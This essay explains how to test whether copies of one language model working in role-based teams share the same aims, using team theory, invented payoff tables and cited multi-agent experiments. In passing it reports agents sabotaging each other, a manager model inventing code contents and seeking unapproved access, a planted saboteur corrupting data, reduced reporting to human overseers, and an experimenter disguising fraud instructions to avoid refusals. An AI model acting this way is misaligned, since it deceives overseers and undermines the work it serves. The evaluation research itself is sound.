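# How to test whether specialized copies of one language model share the same aims

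## Why different behaviour does not prove different aims

A language model is a program that writes text, and increasingly operates other software, by running its input through a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights. A developer can then run many copies of the model at once, each with the same weights but its own prompt, memory and conversation. Developers now build teams of copies in which one plans the work, another does it and others may check it. A copy's role is the job it receives in its prompt or drifts into as the work goes on.

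Copies in different roles are expected to behave differently. They may still be pursuing one goal through different tasks, or they may have come to pursue different goals. For example, a buyer who haggles and an inspector who sends goods back may both be working for the firm, or each for their own department. Shared weights do not show that copies share a goal, since Anthropic has watched copies of one model with contradictory instructions sabotage each other's work on the same piece of software. No study seems to have run all the desirable checks on a single team, from asking the copies what they value to exchanging their roles and memories, so the evidence comes from separate experiments.

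### What copies share and where they differ

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a working agent as a model plus a harness, which is ordinary code that builds the prompts, processes the answers, calls tools and keeps track of state. Copies share the model but differ in the inputs they get from the harness and the actions it allows.

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for how copies of one model can behave differently. In its system, a chief executive agent designs an organisation for the task and hires up to eight specialists, such as a "Data Engineer", all running on the same weights. At time t, an agent draws its next action a from a distribution π(a | θ, c), where θ is the weights and c is the agent's context at that moment: its role description, its information about the task, and whatever it has read and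 done so far. Only c varies from agent to agent. The chief executive also decides which tools each specialist may use.

If two copies had exactly the same context, they would draw from the same distribution, and any difference between them in a single trial would be luck. Any consistent difference between a buyer copy and an inspector copy must therefore come from the prompt, the memory, the information or the tools. The prompt alone can change behaviour a lot. *Beyond Division of Labor* (2026) found that with role prompts a planner agent plans and an executor agent computes, while without them both compute the same quantities.

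The scheme no longer applies after further training, because training changes the weights, θ. Zarov and colleagues mention Kimi K2.5, a system whose developers trained only the agent that gives the orders and froze the subagents' weights. Those agents are no longer strictly copies of one model. A difference in their aims could come from the weights, in which case swapping their prompts would not remove it.

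### Teams, and groups that only look like teams

Economists have a theory of why people who share a goal should act differently. *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (Marschak, 1955) starts with the team, which it calls "a particularly simple form of organization". *Economic Theory of Teams* (Marschak and Radner, 1972) defines a team as an organisation whose members have only common interests, and *Economic Analysis of Teams* (2011) uses the same definition. In the *New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, Radner (2018) adds that the members also share beliefs, but control different decisions and may act on different information. People in real organisations also differ in their goals. The theory assumes a common goal rather than showing that one exists, and *Bayesian Potentials and Information Structures* (Ui, 2008) calls this assumption a technical requirement that keeps the mathematics tractable.

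Let s be the true state of the world, which no member of a team sees in full. Each member i follows a strategy βᵢ, a rule for what to observe, what to tell the others and how to act on what it has learned. A single payoff function ω(β₁, …, βₙ, s) scores the result, and the team wants the strategies that maximize the expected value of ω. These strategies need not resemble each other. Pratt and Zeckhauser, in *Incentive-Based Decentralization*, imagine a central authority that works out what each member is likely to observe, then specifies which message the member should send and which action it should take for every observation.

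Even identical copies with the same information may need to do different things. Suppose two copies face two software bugs, each fix is worth 10, and fixing the same bug twice earns nothing extra. The copies earn 10 in total if they both work on the same bug and 20 if they work on different ones.

In Avalon-M1, Zarov and colleagues trained all their agents on one collective reward and did not estimate each agent's contribution. During training, the share of opening plans that split the building work by component fell from 71% to 36%, while the share that divided the work into building, testing and reviewing rose from 22% to 49%. New ways of dividing work can therefore arise under a shared reward. These results do not establish whether the agents also came to share an aim, because a reward selects for behaviour that scores well, and more than one aim may lead to that behaviour.

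The members of a team can also share a payoff that leaves out something their overseers care about. In the same experiments, reporting to human overseers declined in two of three scenarios. Zarov and colleagues suspect that this happened because nothing in training rewarded such reports, though they did not isolate the cause. A description of the collective goal, meaning the outcome that the whole team is there to serve, therefore needs to specify whose goal it is. In *Incentives in Teams* (Groves, 1973), the payoff function ω expresses the preferences of the head of the organisation.

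Groves then asks what happens when the employees do not share those preferences. Each employee gets a payoff function of his own, ωᵢ, and the team turns into a game between its members. His interest is in pay rules under which such employees behave as if they formed a team. The crudest rule pays a wage of 1 to an employee who does the best thing for the organisation and 0 to one who does not. Someone who cares about nothing except the wage will then do exactly what a devoted colleague would do, for as long as the head can tell what the best thing was. (Groves considers that a quite unreasonable demand on the head of a complex organisation.)

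In a hypothetical example with made-up figures, a firm uses one copy of a model as its buyer and another as its quality inspector. The buyer chooses between a cheap supplier and the usual one, and the inspector chooses between a full and a light inspection.

| Outcome | Firm's profit | Buyer's own payoff | Inspector's own payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap supplier, full inspection | 10 | 5 | 6 |
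| Cheap supplier, light inspection | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Usual supplier, full inspection | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| Usual supplier, light inspection | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Suppose both copies care only about the firm's profit. A full inspection earns more than a light one whichever supplier the buyer picks (10 against 6, or 8 against 7), so the inspector inspects fully. The buyer expects this and picks the cheap supplier, which earns 10 instead of 8. Now suppose each copy cares only about its own column. Both copies act as before, because the inspector still does better with a full inspection (6 against 2, or 8 against 7) and the buyer still does better with the cheap supplier (5 against 3).

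This follows from how the payoffs are built. The buyer's column is the firm's profit, minus 5 whenever the inspection is full, because full inspections delay deliveries. The inspector's column is the firm's profit, minus 4 whenever the supplier is cheap, because cheap goods mean more faults to deal with. Each penalty depends only on what the other copy does, so it cancels out when a copy compares its own two options. Ui analyses a class of such cases, called potential games, in which any change in a member's action alters that member's payoff by exactly as much as it alters one function common to all members. The stable outcomes of such a game, in which no member gains by changing its own action alone, are the same as those of a team that has the common function as its payoff.

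Watching this buyer and this inspector do their jobs for a year would not show which column each cares about, but asking each to pick a row would. Profit is highest with the cheap supplier and a full inspection, the buyer's own payoff with the usual supplier and a light inspection, and the inspector's own payoff with the usual supplier and a full inspection. The disagreement shows only when a copy has a say in something beyond its own job. A tester can therefore use a common decision, which is an identical choice given to all the copies that falls outside every role's own duties.

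### Targets that a copy would drop

A role usually comes with a role target, a measure that the copy is instructed to improve. In the invented firm, the buyer's target is purchasing cost and the inspector's is the share of faulty goods that pass inspection. A copy can work hard at its target without having adopted it as an aim.

An assigned target differs from an aim in what the copy does when the target stops being useful. For example, customers might start to pay more for reliability, so that cheap parts now lose the firm money, and the buyer copy knows it. If low cost was only an assigned target, the copy will stop pursuing it. If the copy keeps choosing cheap parts anyway, low cost has become an aim, at least in the sense that matters for these tests. Two copies have different aims when they rank the same outcomes differently even though they have the same information and face the same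 choice.

In an awkward intermediate case, the copy carries on because its prompt still orders it to. This counts as a different aim under the definition just given, because the copy is putting cost ahead of the firm. But the aim would disappear along with the prompt, which matters a great deal to someone who has to repair the team.

A copy can also be partly in character. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes an exploratory experiment that gave two models, Gemma and Qwen, one objective for a character they played and another for themselves. The models were told that the character, Alpha, and its portfolio were fictional, that they would not receive Alpha's gains, and that their own performance had a separate score. In one condition, concealing information preserved Alpha's gains and lowered the model's score. Both objectives had some effect on whether the models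 preferred to report the information. The score moved Gemma's preference by about 6 percentage points and Alpha's payoff moved it by about 1; for Qwen the figures were 11 and 3. When the two objectives conflicted directly, preference shifted towards the model's own score by about 5 points for Gemma and 8 for Qwen. The sizes of these effects are not strong evidence, because the models represented the character's payoff less reliably and the stakes on the two sides were not comparable. Still, if the pattern holds up, a copy assigned the role of a buyer may often be mostly, but not entirely, playing a character.

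### Shared weights and the pull of roles

The copies' shared training is a decent reason to expect them to share aims, since whatever it instilled is present in all of them. Training can even override the role a copy is given. *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* (2026) describes an experiment in which some models were managers, meant to reason without acting, and others were workers, meant to act without setting strategy. A manager with access to the code stopped delegating and read the files itself. In a variant, the manager was told that it could not read files and that workers would do so. It asked a human user to approve read access, described fixes without assigning a worker to make them, or made up what the code contained. The paper's explanation is that training had produced agents that reason and act in a single session, and that the models drifted back to this under pressure.

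Two copies with the same work habits can still disagree about which outcome is better. Copies with identical weights can also share a disposition that only some prompts trigger. If the model favours low prices whenever its prompt mentions purchasing, every copy would have that disposition, but only the copy assigned to buy things would show it.

The opposite expectation draws on role theory, a framework in social psychology and sociology. According to this theory, much of what people do follows from roles such as teacher, parent or child, which exist before anyone fills them and come with expectations. People move between several roles in a day and act differently in each. Within one setting, a role can be hard to leave because everyone else keeps responding to it. A school bully who is kind for a week finds his classmates as wary as before and gains little from the change, but he may be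 a good team-mate at basketball practice, where nobody knows him as a bully.

The way other copies treat a specialized copy could change its behaviour. If one copy is the inspector, the others address it as the inspector, bring it faults and expect it to object. Over a long project, those messages accumulate in its context c, which is the part of π(a | θ, c) that can change. A copy that looked fine when tested alone may therefore not stay that way when it works with others.

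The argument rests on an analogy with people, and role theory concerns conduct more than motives. In an online game, the same character can serve as a healer or a front-line fighter. The rest of the party needs to know which, but they all want to win the same fight in either case. The two expectations differ on whether a role changes only what a copy does or also which outcome it would pick if it could choose. Neither the copies' common training nor the sociology shows which is right.

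### A gap of fifty points

In the invented firm, the collective goal is the firm's profit. That goal belongs to the managers, who also decide which finished batches go to customers, so the decision is outside both copies' roles. Over many trials, the managers describe a doubtful batch to each copy and ask whether it recommends shipping the batch. The buyer recommends shipping in 70% of trials and the inspector in 20%. At least four things could explain the difference.

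Copies of a model may act differently because their tasks, tools or information differ, while still ranking outcomes for the team in the same way. Even when asked about a decision outside their duties, they may answer as if each were contributing one view to a meeting. A copy that works as a buyer may argue for keeping goods moving and one that works as an inspector may argue for caution, each assuming that a manager will weigh both arguments. Either copy might answer differently if told that its answer alone would decide the matter.

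Copies with the same aims may also act differently because one lacks a fact that the other has. Suppose shipping a sound batch scores 10, shipping a faulty one scores −30, and holding the batch scores 0 (figures again invented). If p is the probability of a fault, the expected score from shipping is 10(1 − p) − 30p, or 10 − 40p, so shipping is better than holding whenever p is below one quarter. A copy working as a buyer, knowing only the supplier's good record, might put p at 0.1 and expect shipping to score 6. A copy working as an inspector, having seen a sample fail, might put p at 0.4 and expect −6. They give opposite advice despite using the same payoff function, and they should agree once both have seen the sample. Narrow instructions can leave a similar gap. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports subagents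 focusing on one part of a project and dropping the ethical constraints on the whole.

A third possibility is a role-bound aim, which any copy would develop in a given role and keep only while it has that role. Scrapping a batch means buying the materials again, which raises purchasing costs, so any copy in the buyer's job might come to prefer shipping the batch, even when it knows the firm would do better to hold it.

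The aim could instead be history-bound, meaning that it comes from what the copy has accumulated in memory. For example, the buyer's notes might contain months of complaints about late deliveries, so the copy now tries to avoid delay above all else. It would keep this aim if the managers made it the inspector, and a fresh copy in the buyer's job would not have it.

These causes can also combine, and the two percentages don't show how much of the fifty-point gap each one explains. They also don't show which copy's role changed its recommendations. A copy with no role might recommend shipping as often as the buyer does, in which case the buyer's role may have changed nothing and the inspector's caution needs explaining. We also can't tell which copy gives the firm better advice, because that depends on how likely the batch is to be faulty, which nobody has specified.

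## Setting up the comparison: measuring specialization and building controls

The managers of the invented firm have two percentages, 70 for the buyer and 20 for the inspector, and four possible explanations for the gap. Before they test any explanation, they need to know exactly how the two copies differ, how much the percentages would change if they asked again, and whether the copies do different work. They also need to check whether their tests work by trying them on teams whose aims they already know.

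### Recording and freezing the copies

Copies differ only in what the harness shows them or lets them do, so a tester can list every difference: the role prompt, the accumulated notes, the messages each copy has received, the documents and tools it can open, its place in the speaking order, and its name. Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues (2026), in *Even More Deception*, gave players random four-character names because earlier research on similar games had found gender bias.

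The record matters most when the tester removes a role. In many systems the same template contains a copy's role instructions and its feedback, so someone who rewrites it can cut off the feedback without noticing. *Beyond Division of Labor* describes an experiment in which missing feedback made roles appear to help. Teams of a planner, an executor and a reviewer solved competition mathematics problems, and an evaluator with access to the correct answers sent back a hint after each wrong answer. The template for teams without roles had no slot for these hints. With the model gemma-4, teams without roles eventually corrected 5% of the problems they first got wrong, compared with 22% for teams with roles. When the hints were restored, the teams without roles corrected 61%.

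Next, the tester saves each copy's context and any files it works on. The model itself keeps nothing between calls, so these are enough to restart the copy from that moment any number of times. The tester questions only restarted copies, because a question put to the running team could change how it behaves. For example, if the tester asked the working buyer whether it would give up a discount to protect the firm's profit, the question could end up in the buyer's notes and perhaps in its messages to the inspector. The tester would then be studying a team that had discussed the subject. Each question should also go to a fresh restart, so that one answer cannot influence the next.

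Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, went further and tested every state a copy could be in. Their copies met in pairs, and each chose one of two words, scoring points if both chose the same one. A copy remembered up to its last five meetings. Each meeting can go four ways, so there are 1 + 4 + 4² + 4³ + 4⁴ + 4⁵ = 1,365 possible memories, and the researchers recorded the model's probability of choosing each word in each case. Nobody can do that for a copy that works as a buyer and has months of notes. A tester has to pick moments instead, such as before the first task, at intervals through the work, and just before a disputed decision.

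### How much a copy differs from itself

Two restarts of the same saved buyer will not always give the same answer. Models usually pick each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. A temperature of zero removes this deliberate randomness, but some variation remains. In *Beyond Division of Labor*, two sets of gemma-4 teams ran at temperature zero with prompts that were identical until the evaluator's first verdict. The verdicts agreed on 1,496 of 1,598 problems. On the other 6% or so, the same prompts led to a right answer in one run and a wrong answer in the other.

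Suppose the firm's managers ask each copy about the doubtful batch 100 times. The 95% margin of error on the fifty-point gap is then about 12 points either way. With only ten trials per copy, the margin would be about 38 points, and the managers could say little about the gap except that it probably exists.

More questions to the same saved state do nothing about a second kind of variation. The buyer's notes might be full of complaints about late deliveries because one supplier happened to have a bad month early on, and all 100 trials would share that accident. The tester has to start the whole team again from the beginning, several times, and save new copies from each run. If σ_b² is the variance between runs and σ_w² is the variance between trials within a run, then the average over R runs with T trials each has the variance

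σ_b²/R + σ_w²/(RT).

Raising T shrinks only the second term. For example, if the buyer's rate of recommending shipment has a standard deviation of 15 points from run to run (another invented figure), 500 trials on a single buyer give a standard error of about 15 points, while 100 trials on each of five buyers give about 7.

Small teams' results can vary more from run to run. Flint and colleagues simulated groups of GPT-4o copies choosing between "White" and "African". Groups of three settled on "African" in about 60% of runs, groups of ten in 72% and groups of 100 in 98%. Someone who watched a single group of three reach full agreement could easily have mistaken its choice for a fixed preference of the model.

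The managers can now compare the gap between the buyer and the inspector with the gap between two restarts of one buyer and the gap between buyers from separate runs. They should also question a copy that has the same information but no role, to see which role changed the answer.

### Whether the copies divide the work

Copies with different job titles may all be doing the same job. *Beyond Division of Labor* measures this in one way by counting the share of opening rounds in which all three copies state their own final answer, acting as three solvers in a row instead of a team. For each of the three models in the experiment, this happened in at most 12% of opening rounds with role prompts and at least 84% without them.

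Another measure compares the numbers in the planner's message with those in the executor's. If A and B are the two sets of numbers, their overlap is |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, which is 0 if they have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical. Some overlap arises by accident, so the experimenters subtracted the typical overlap between planners and executors working on different problems. With roles, this left 0.159 for gemma-4 and 0.145 for Llama-3.3. Without roles, it left 0.449 and 0.432. (A logging fault makes the third model's figure without roles useless.)

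Most of the change comes from the planner. The executor nearly always states an answer, with or without a role. The gemma-4 planner never stated one under its role prompt, but did 98% of the time without it. The experimenters trace the whole division of labour to one instruction in the planner's prompt not to do the executor's job of answering. Their role-free prompt also asked every copy for an answer, so part of the rise reflects that request.

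If one sentence can switch a specialization on and off, the planner is probably following its prompt, and there is little reason to think it has acquired a new aim. Blocking a copy's output does not guarantee that it specializes, either. The experimenters also gave the planner a form with no field for an answer, but a model acting as judge still found no real division of labour in 7% to 19% of opening rounds, because the planner could work out the solution anyway. The invented firm's managers should therefore ignore job titles and count what their copies do, such as how many quotes each requests and how many samples each examines.

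The reviewer is harder to interpret. In later rounds where its prompt allowed approval, the gemma-4 reviewer declined to submit the team's answer 75% of the time, compared with 4% for the third copy in role-free teams. This caution left more errors uncorrected. In a single exploratory run where the experimenters overrode the reviewer and submitted every answer, the team corrected 61% of its initial errors instead of 20%. So the role changed how a copy decided, as well as which work it did. But approving answers was the reviewer's own duty, so we can't infer from its refusals how it would choose in a common decision.

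### Specialists nobody appointed

Copies can also drift apart without instructions to specialize. Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2024) gave an early demonstration in *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality Through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities*. They placed ten copies of Llama 2, a small model from 2023, on a grid. The copies started with no personalities or memories. At each step, a copy sent a message to its neighbours, summarized its situation for its own memory, and moved. The copies took a 93-question personality test at the start and again after 100 steps. At the start, nine copies had one personality type and the tenth had a neighbouring type, although it differed from the others only in name and position. By the end there were five types. The change in types overstates how far the copies drifted, because they began close to the midpoint on three of the test's four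 scales, where a few changed answers can change the type.

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) followed six agents for about twelve weeks as they wrote, made things and tried to earn money online. The researchers converted each text into a point in space, with similar texts close together, and calculated a silhouette score. The score is (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is a text's average distance from the same agent's other texts and b is its average distance from the texts of the nearest other agent. It is near 0 when the agents' texts mix and near 1 when they form separate clusters. For texts that the agents produced unprompted, the score rose from about zero in early April to a peak in mid-May, then stayed well above its starting level. For their conversations with each other, it stayed near zero.

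OpenLife isn't a clean test of copies, however, because two of the agents ran on Claude, two on Gemini, one on GPT and one on Gemma, and the researchers changed the system during the run. They caution that the score reflects the agents' concerns and behavior rather than a stable personality.

In a small informal pilot, three copies of Claude debated a series of claims as proposer, critic and synthesizer. Their vocabularies drifted apart over about fifty rounds when each copy kept a memory, and showed no significant trend when none did. But the average distance between vocabularies was almost the same in both conditions, and each condition was run only once, which is too little to rely on.

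The largest example comes from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Forty-five agents received the same prompt to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each had its own machine, and they all shared a forum. Anthropic reports that the agents built their own tools and learned to specialize in particular kinds of flaw. Using Claude Mythos Preview, this swarm found 266 flaws, while independent agents assigned to fixed sections of code found 21. The swarm processed about four times as much text and searched more widely, and the two methods were about equally efficient on the code that both groups covered. Anthropic doesn't report a measure of specialization, so we can't tell how strong it was or how long an agent kept to its specialty.

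The same post also gives evidence that agents behave alike. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) named "mvp-game-loop". Agents writing fiction on any subject they liked repeatedly chose the title "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

These findings are compatible given what each copy had in its context. The game-builders started at the same time with nearly identical contexts, so they were sampling from nearly the same distribution. The bug-hunters ran for a long time and could read about each other's work on a forum, which probably gave their contexts time to diverge.

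How long agents stay specialized may depend on what records the system keeps. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Dochkina (2026) let eight agents choose their own roles for each task, and they came up with 5,006 role names. Dochkina argues that a language model's role is a function activated by the task, which the agent can freely exchange for another. In the paper's other experiments, the system kept a profile of each agent's skills and assigned work to match. An index of role stability, which was near zero when agents chose their own roles, reached 0.75 with 4 agents and 0.91 with 64. The agents may have stayed specialized because the system used their profiles to keep giving them the same kind of work.

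Neither result is about aims. A copy may have no difficulty calling itself an architect on one task and an analyst on the next, but we can't tell from role names whether a copy that has spent months buying would still favour low prices when working as an inspector.

### Biases that appear only in company

Testing each copy alone before the work starts can miss a preference that the group acquires later. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 copies of a model play a naming game. Randomly paired copies each picked a letter from a list of ten, gained points if they matched, lost points if they didn't, and remembered their last five meetings. The prompt did not mention a larger group, but with each of four models the whole group ended up using a single letter, within 15 rounds for all but the oldest model. Some letters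 won much more often than others, even with two models whose copies showed no significant preference on their first move.

A version with two letters, M and Q, shows how the bias arises. After a successful meeting, a copy nearly always repeated its letter, and after a failure it nearly always switched. The copies showed no significant preference in the first two moves. But on the third move, a copy that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M with probability 0.85. A copy with the mirror-image history chose Q with probability 0.45, although the two probabilities would have been equal if the letters were interchangeable. M then appeared in more successful meetings, which made the copies still more likely to use it.

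Flint and colleagues tested eleven word pairs and found that a group could strengthen its members' initial preference, create one where they had none, or reverse it. For example, a single Llama copy preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more preferred "gay".

"Bias" here means a preference between options that earn the same points. Flint and colleagues note that it does not directly correspond to misalignment with human values, and a letter that everyone adopts because matching earns points is not evidence of a new aim. But the experiments matter for choosing which states to test. In the two-letter game, each copy already had the bias but showed it only with certain memories, so a test with an empty memory could not find it. States saved from a working team can reveal such a bias if the team is about as large as the one the firm runs.

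### Teams with known aims

A tester can check whether a test of aims works by building two kinds of control team. In the first, the members secretly have different objectives, and a good test flags the team. In the second, the members all have the same objective, but their tasks, tools and information differ as much as in the first team, and a good test passes the team. Without the second kind, a test that flagged every team with different roles, such as a buyer and an inspector, would seem to work perfectly.

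Suppose a test flags 18 of 20 teams with different objectives, but also 6 of 20 teams with a single objective (the figures are invented). The test is then three times as likely to flag a divided team as a united one. If the managers initially believe that one team in ten is divided, a flag should raise their estimate of the chance that the flagged team is divided to only one in four, because out of 100 teams, the test would flag 9 of the 10 divided ones and 27 of the 90 united ones.

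Fauchard and colleagues assigned objectives to players in Werewolf, a game in which two hidden werewolves eliminate villagers at night and the players vote each day to exile a suspect. The six players on the village side include a seer, who can discover one player's role each night, and a doctor, who can protect one player. The researchers changed one player's objective at a time, and ran 30 games for each combination of model, role and objective. The three objectives were to help the player's own side win, to survive regardless of who won, and to secretly help the other side win. Because the player's role stays fixed, any consistent change in behavior comes from the objective, which makes this a good design for a calibrating team to follow.

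Some of the changes were easy to see. With Qwen 3.5, doctors who cared only about surviving protected themselves 38% of the time, compared with 6% for loyal doctors. Game results were much less sensitive. A saboteur on the village side significantly reduced the village's win rate, but a selfish player had a statistically significant effect in only a few combinations. Selfish players did not survive significantly more often either, though a related paper, *Objective Misalignment in LLM-based Multi Agent Social Deception Game*, reports that misaligned players often achieved their own objectives. A test based on results alone would miss a copy that has a different aim but is bad at pursuing it.

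*How Do AI Agents Handle a Traitor in Their Midst?* describes an experiment that planted an objective in a team with a more ordinary job. Six copies of an OpenAI model analysed random networks and wrote a scientific report. In six runs, one copy received a secret briefing with five instructions that would distort the results, and in five control runs, no copy did. The coordinator shuffled the other jobs between runs, so the briefing went to copies in different roles.

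The briefing led the copy to behave differently in each role. As a simulation lead, the copy corrupted the raw data, and in one run the auditor caught this by reading the copy's code before it had produced any output. As the analyst, the copy divided every measure by log(n). When the auditor objected, the copy documented the step but kept it, and the auditor signed off. A test designed to detect one of these patterns could easily miss the other.

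This team is less suitable for calibration than it seems. The model refused direct instructions to commit fraud, so the experimenter presented the distortions as "non-negotiable scientific standards" and warned the copy to be suspicious of its colleagues. That copy may therefore have shared its colleagues' aim of producing a sound report and differed only in having false information. To plant a different aim, a tester should give all the copies the same facts and change only the outcome that one copy is told to prefer. Anthropic's copies with contradictory instructions are closer to this design, and a good test should flag them.

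Objectives that a tester plants in a prompt may also be easier to detect than aims that developed from months of notes, so the firm should plant some objectives in a copy's memory instead.

### Why wording is a poor guide to aims

Vocabulary distance and the silhouette score need only logs that the firm already has, but as measures of aims they can fail on both kinds of calibrating team. A buyer writes about discounts and an inspector about cracks, so their wording would be far apart even if they had the same objective.

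Fauchard and colleagues found the opposite in Werewolf. They converted the players' texts into points, much as in OpenLife, and used an algorithm to sort them into groups. The groups largely matched the players' objectives for private reasoning but hardly did for public statements. The match for private reasoning may be partly because players repeated the objective from their prompts. Counting particular acts was more informative than comparing whole texts. Loyal seers disclosed their role or findings in 53% of their public statements, compared with 37% for seers who cared only about surviving.

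The invented firm's managers may therefore learn no more about the copies' aims from their daily messages than from their daily choices. They need to give every copy the same decision, and the easiest way to start is to ask each one which row of the payoff table it would pick.

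## Asking each copy what it values and comparing the answers

The invented firm's payoff table has four rows, and a tester could ask each copy to choose between the rows in each of the six possible pairs. Two pairs differ only in the supplier, which is the buyer's own decision. These pairs can't reveal whether the buyer is loyal or selfish, because either kind of buyer would choose the same supplier, as it does in its daily work. The other four pairs differ in the inspection, and two of those also differ in the supplier. In all four, the loyal and selfish buyers would give opposite answers.

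Comparing the copies only with each other can also miss a problem, because they can agree while both depart from the collective goal. Suppose the choice is between the cheap supplier with a full inspection and the usual supplier with a light one. The firm earns more from the first option (10 against 7), but a selfish buyer prefers the second (7 against 5), and so does a selfish inspector (7 against 6). The tester therefore also needs the managers' ranking, since the profit is the managers' goal.

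### Asking about results instead of duties

An inspector copy that says "inspect more" may only be describing its job. Similarly, a goalkeeper who says that stopping shots matters most still wants the same result as the striker. To compare what the copies want, the tester has to ask them about outcomes, and has to write those outcomes because real teams don't come with a payoff table that lists them.

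A better item describes two results for the firm and leaves out how anyone achieved them. For example, in one result the firm delivers every order on time and customers return 2% of the goods, and in the other it delivers one order in ten late and customers return almost nothing. The item should also give the profit in each case. If the profits are equal, a consistent choice shows only how the copy breaks ties, but if they differ, the choice shows whether the copy would give up some of the firm's profit to get the result it prefers.

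The question must also make clear whose preference it concerns. "Which year would the managers prefer?" tests whether the copy knows the collective goal. "Which year would you choose, if your answer settled the matter?" tests the copy's own preference and discourages it from arguing one side as if in a meeting. The two questions should go to separate restarts of the buyer. If the buyer correctly names the managers' favourite but chooses the other year, the two answers together suggest that it knows the collective goal but doesn't share it.

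### Questionnaires, forced choices and interviews

Psychologists already have questionnaires about values. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) gave six models a 57-item questionnaire that covers 19 values, such as caring for people one is close to and obeying rules. Each item describes a person, and the respondent rates from 1 to 6 how similar it is to that person. Some respondents give high marks to everything, so the researchers subtracted each respondent's average mark from its score on each value. The adjusted scores show which values a respondent holds more strongly than others.

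The buyer and the inspector could both take such a questionnaire, but its items are about how a person lives, and the two copies could agree on all 57 while disagreeing about whether to ship a faulty batch. We also can't assume that a score means the same thing for a model as for a person. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) calls this the problem of construct equivalence, and treats scores as patterns in a model's responses without claiming that they reflect a psychological state.

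A model's questionnaire scores may not match the rest of its output. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compares models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions. Tuning changed both the models' questionnaire answers and the values expressed in the text they generated, but in different ways. The cosine similarity between the two sets of changes averaged −0.10, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated.

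In a forced choice, the copy picks the better of two outcomes, so it doesn't need a rating scale. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had five models compare 50 outcomes, including winning money, saving 100 dogs, nuclear war and the model's own replacement. Each model judged all 1,225 possible pairs ten times in each order in each of five settings, making 122,500 choices per model.

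From these choices the researchers estimated a utility μ for each outcome, along with a noise term σ for how much its appeal varies from one judgement to the next. In a model of this kind, the probability of choosing A over B is

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives 50% when the utilities are equal and approaches 100% as A pulls ahead. The estimates show how strongly a copy prefers one outcome to another, as well as the order. The firm's managers could use them to work out how many late deliveries each copy would accept to avoid one faulty batch. Ten outcomes would make only 45 pairs.

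In an open interview, the tester asks the copy to describe a good year for the firm and explain its answer. The copy might mention an outcome the tester hadn't thought of, such as keeping a small supplier in business. But the answers are hard to score. Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, used GPT-4o to classify essays, social media posts and chat replies, and checked its labels against their own for 100 examples. Agreement was 0.68 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is respectable, but the errors could easily be as large as a modest difference between two roles. A scorer will also recognize an inspector from its talk of cracks and samples, and may then expect it to be cautious. Interviews are probably most useful for finding outcomes to put into forced-choice questions.

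### Rewording, reversing and repeating the questions

Models often favour an option because of its position. When Trhlik and colleagues had models compare countries, the models made the same choice after the two options were swapped in only about 80% of trials. *Greener Than Humans?* (Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues, 2026) dropped three models from a survey because their answers depended on the order of the options.

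The usual remedy is to present each item equally often in both orders and average the results. *Humanizing LLMs* (2025), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which models' results on a personality test agreed across option orders after 30 repetitions. However, averaging makes a copy that always picks the first option look indifferent between the outcomes, because it chooses each one 50% of the time. The tester should therefore also record how often reversing the order changes the answer.

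The wording of a question also affects the answers. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) compares 100 independent runs of each of several models with people who took the same tests twice. The models' scores varied far more than the people's and depended more on how the test items were phrased. A tester who writes only one version of each question may be measuring the copies' reactions to its wording rather than their values.

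Erisken, Gothard and colleagues (2025), in *MAEBE*, tried a more demanding check called double inversion. They rewrote each of 90 moral statements to take the opposite position and reversed the answer scale. One original statement is that people struggling to survive have a moral duty to split their food evenly with strangers, and 7 means "strongly agree". The inverted statement is that it is a moral duty to put your own food supply first, and 7 now means "strongly disagree". A high number should favour sharing in both versions, so a model with a settled view should give about the same number twice.

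The researchers gave both versions to six models, 12 times each, in a new session every time. On statements about harming some people to help others, most models' scores shifted a lot, sometimes from one side of neutral to the other. The models' explanations suggested they had understood the reversed logic. Erisken and colleagues suspect that training against harmful answers made the models react to whichever harm the statement mentioned first.

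The inverted statements are not always true opposites, though. Someone who thinks that sharing food is kind but optional would reject both duties. They would score 1 or 2 on the original version and 6 or 7 on the inverted one, so they would look inconsistent even though their view is coherent. The managers can avoid this by making the copies choose between two outcomes, because preferring late deliveries to faulty goods rules out the reverse.

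The task in which a question is asked can affect the answer more than the question's wording. In the country comparisons, Trhlik and colleagues asked the same questions on their own and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. For Llama-3.3-70B, changing the task produced a significant difference in 37% of comparisons, compared with 10% for paraphrasing and 5% for changing the temperature. In the experiment with 50 outcomes, the overall order changed little between tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. For a typical pair of outcomes, the ratio of their utilities was about two and a half times as large in one task as in another.

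Suppose one copy works as a buyer and another as an inspector. If their managers question the buyer halfway through a purchase order and the inspector halfway through a test report, the answers could differ simply because the copies are writing different documents. The managers should therefore ask both copies the same questions during the same task, then repeat them during a few others. Leaving out the task doesn't solve the problem, because Trhlik and colleagues, who tested models that had not been given roles, found that asking without a task was itself an unusual setting, with results often far from the average of the other settings.

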